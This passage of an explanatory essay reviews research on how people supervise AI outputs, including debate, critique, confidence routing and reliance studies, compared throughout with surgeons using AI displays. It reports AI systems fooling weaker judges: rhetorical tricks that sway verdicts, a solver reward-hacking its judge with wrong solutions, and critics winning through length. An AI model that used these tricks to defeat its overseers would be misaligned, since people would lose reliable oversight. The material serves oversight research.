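Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, individual raters without help 75.1 percent, and a majority vote among those raters 80.6 percent. The AI's higher overall accuracy doesn't mean people should be left out, because on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the unaided majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent.

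Jain and colleagues used the AI's answer when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human raters' majority answer otherwise. The raters were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the 15 percent of sentences where their answer was used, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. When the raters also saw search results and quotes, the combined accuracy reached 91.3 percent. The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so it may do slightly worse on new ones. Some of the later raters had taken part before, and practice may explain part of their success.

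This method uses the score to decide which cases the rater sees, rather than to tell the rater how much to trust a verdict. A display that abstains works similarly, leaving doubtful tissue to the surgeon. The method works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people are better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low. No one checks the other 85 percent of the sentences, including those the AI gets wrong with high confidence. That may be acceptable for rating chatbot answers, but it would not be for an AI system that people suspect of hiding something.

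In a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3 to 74.1 percent. Assigning cases by confidence still helped, but the quotes no longer did. Showing the full output with verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent. A display that helps beginners can therefore make people less accurate once they are good at the task. Surgeons have years of practice at their work, so the display that worked best in the earlier round may not suit them.

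### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

People with plenty of time may still fail to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have known the answers.

For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also saw six questions it had written to guide their research. After updating their probabilities, everyone spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and then gave a final judgement.

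GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. Participants who had the research guidance were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. At 20 minutes per question, each participant spent about 16 hours on research and did no better than someone who had copied all of GPT-4's answers.

Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. One of them, having found nothing that disputed the answer, explained that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". But finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if the search was unlikely to turn one up. A surgeon who looks again at an unmarked margin and sees nothing alarming could make the same mistake, because a small cancer may not be visible to the eye.

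The guidance was poor. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged only 39 percent of its research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A current model would probably write better guidance, but it would also be right more often, which gives people more reason to trust it when it is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, the conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter than those that ended in a wrong one, and people did best when they had no conversation. This suggests that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. That strategy improves accuracy as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it provides no supervision once the model knows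 more than they do about everything.

### Debates and critiques

An AI could instead give the person reasons to doubt an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one way to do this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute when the two systems are equally capable. Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser, whom the researchers assign to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

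In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges who heard two people debate were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for judges who heard one adviser. The advantage disappeared when AI systems replaced the human debaters, with judges right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent after hearing one adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) examined why human judges chose wrong answers. With a single adviser, 14 percent of the errors came from judges who followed a wrong adviser without plausible evidence. In debates, which give judges more to check, a quarter of the errors came from inattention, such as misreading the debate or overlooking key evidence, compared with 11 percent with a single adviser.

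Two more recent experiments recorded what judges believed beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known developments in science and technology and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

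| Experiment | Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Mainstream views on COVID-19 | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Sceptical views on COVID-19 | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | About half with a false belief | 41.3%, then 57.6% | 51.3%, then 48.8% |

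Debate moved judges towards the truth in both experiments. But the judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6 percent is only modestly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The comparison also favours debate, because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A real AI system is much more useful, since it gives the answer it finds most likely and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that chose its own answer. The two opposing write-ups in the DeepMind study did not help raters, perhaps because there was so much to read.

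A critique is simpler, since one AI system just lists what is wrong with another's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI tested this on computer code, AI critics found more bugs than paid reviewers but also invented some. Reviewers working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a longer debate when the judge was a weaker AI model. The critique helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. It is uncertain whether human judges check claims this way under time pressure, but such checking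 is a sensible condition for people too.

AI critics can also outperform experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of published research papers. The best AI reviewer scored 60.0 percent on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, versus 48.2 percent for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. However, the AI reviewers repeated one another's points far more than the human reviewers, so a second AI critic adds less independent evidence than a second person would.

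A surgeon has no time during an operation for a debate about the AI's output, but the display could include a few words on why that output might be wrong. For example, "Not suspicious, sparse scan" takes a second to read and gives the surgeon a specific reason to keep looking.

### Five design proposals

Designers should show the evidence before any label. The DeepMind study supports this most directly, and another fact-checking experiment suggests why it might work. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on each claim, with two source documents they could open. Of those who saw no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who saw one. An explanation seems to replace some of the checking it is meant to support. But participants still accepted 36 percent of the AI's wrong verdicts, with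 no significant difference between the groups, so access to evidence protects them only partly. Neither experiment tested showing the evidence first and then a label, which is what a surgeon would need. When the system leaves a margin unmarked, the display would have to show what the system had examined.

The interface should record the person's judgement before showing the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that does this, then displays the two assessments side by side. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. A shared critique may remove informative disagreement among reviewers.

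Recording a person's own answer before they see the AI's is useful mainly because nobody can measure how far the AI moved them without it. Answering first does not by itself keep people independent, since the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers had also stated their own view beforehand. Independent answers can also be combined. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of people who had read the same debate, weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3 percent of the time. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

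A system should keep its scores even if it normally shows only a label. Without them, nobody could have sent the 280 doubtful sentences to people, and no hospital could move the threshold when a missed cancer matters more than usual. An investigator could not tell whether a wrong "not suspicious" had scored close to the threshold or far from it. But raters who saw a confidence figure beside the verdict relied on the AI too much, so the score is probably more useful for deciding which cases need a closer look than as something permanently displayed.

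Supervisors should plant known errors in an AI system's output to measure reliance on it. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs. They caught more of the false positives (51 percent) than of the false negatives (40 percent), which fits the difficulty radiologists have with cancers the AI missed. Yet they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after planted errors (21 percent) than after correct output (17 percent). A test of surgeons on stored scans should therefore record their final decisions as well as whether they notice the errors.

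Developers should report the performance of the AI alone, people alone, and people aided by the AI. The freelancers' answers improved greatly after they saw GPT-4's answer and did their research, but GPT-4 alone did at least as well, so the improvement does not show that the combination succeeded. In the DeepMind study, the combination beat both the AI and the people working alone, which readers can see only because the paper gives all three figures.

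### Where the comparison with surgery breaks down

Surgeons would probably do better than the oversight experiments suggest, because they know a great deal about what they are looking at. A surgeon can see that an outline lying across the carotid artery is wrong, while a freelancer who has never heard of Lojban cannot recognise a bad translation. The people who supervise advanced AI systems may be closer to the freelancer, because they will be judging work beyond any human expert. Surgeons can be in the same position, for example when they receive a tumour type from a DNA sequencer and cannot check it by eye.

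Surgeons also often learn the correct answer eventually, for example from the pathology report on a breast margin. Most of the proposals above depend on such answers, because without them nobody can calibrate a score, be sure that a planted error is an error or calculate aided accuracy. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to become harder to obtain as AI improves. Researchers can test people on problems whose answers are known, but they can't confirm that people who catch errors in those problems will also catch them in problems without a known answer. Surgeons face a version of this problem with maps of safe and unsafe tissue.

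The most serious difference is that a language model trained on people's approval is rewarded for output they find convincing, whether or not it is true. A medical classifier's heat map may be misleading, but the classifier isn't trained to convince the surgeon. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the AAAI paper, cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers. Because the researchers assigned the advisers to the wrong side half the time, the judges became less accurate.

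Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, faulty logic or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified the biased side. Those participants chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. The researchers had told the AI to use these tricks, so the experiment shows that people are vulnerable to them but not that AI systems would use them unprompted.

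Training can produce something similar without such instructions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one AI system solved mathematics problems, another criticised its solutions, and a weaker model judged the exchange. Without the critic, the solver gradually learned to win the judge's approval with wrong solutions. Adding the critic largely prevented this, but in early runs the critic learned to write ever longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. The judge was an AI model, so a person might have been harder or easier to fool.

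Showing a supervisor more information could therefore make their judgement worse. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out the conditions needed for debate training to make an AI system safe. One is that people's judgements contain only limited systematic error, and the paper describes good human input as likely to be among the hardest parts to achieve.

When the AI might be trying to persuade, a supervisor who is shown evidence first also needs access to the full source, or to a second system set up to find what the first left out. In the DeepMind study, software checked that every quote came from the web page, which rules out invented evidence but not a one-sided selection of genuine quotes. In the detective stories, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This is only a correlation,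 but it suggests that supervisors should spend their limited time on material they can check rather than on the AI's account of it.

A one-word verdict has an advantage in AI supervision that it lacks in surgery, because a system that can output only "true" or "false" can do very little to persuade through rhetoric. The verdict can still be a lie, and someone with no other evidence can only accept or ignore it.
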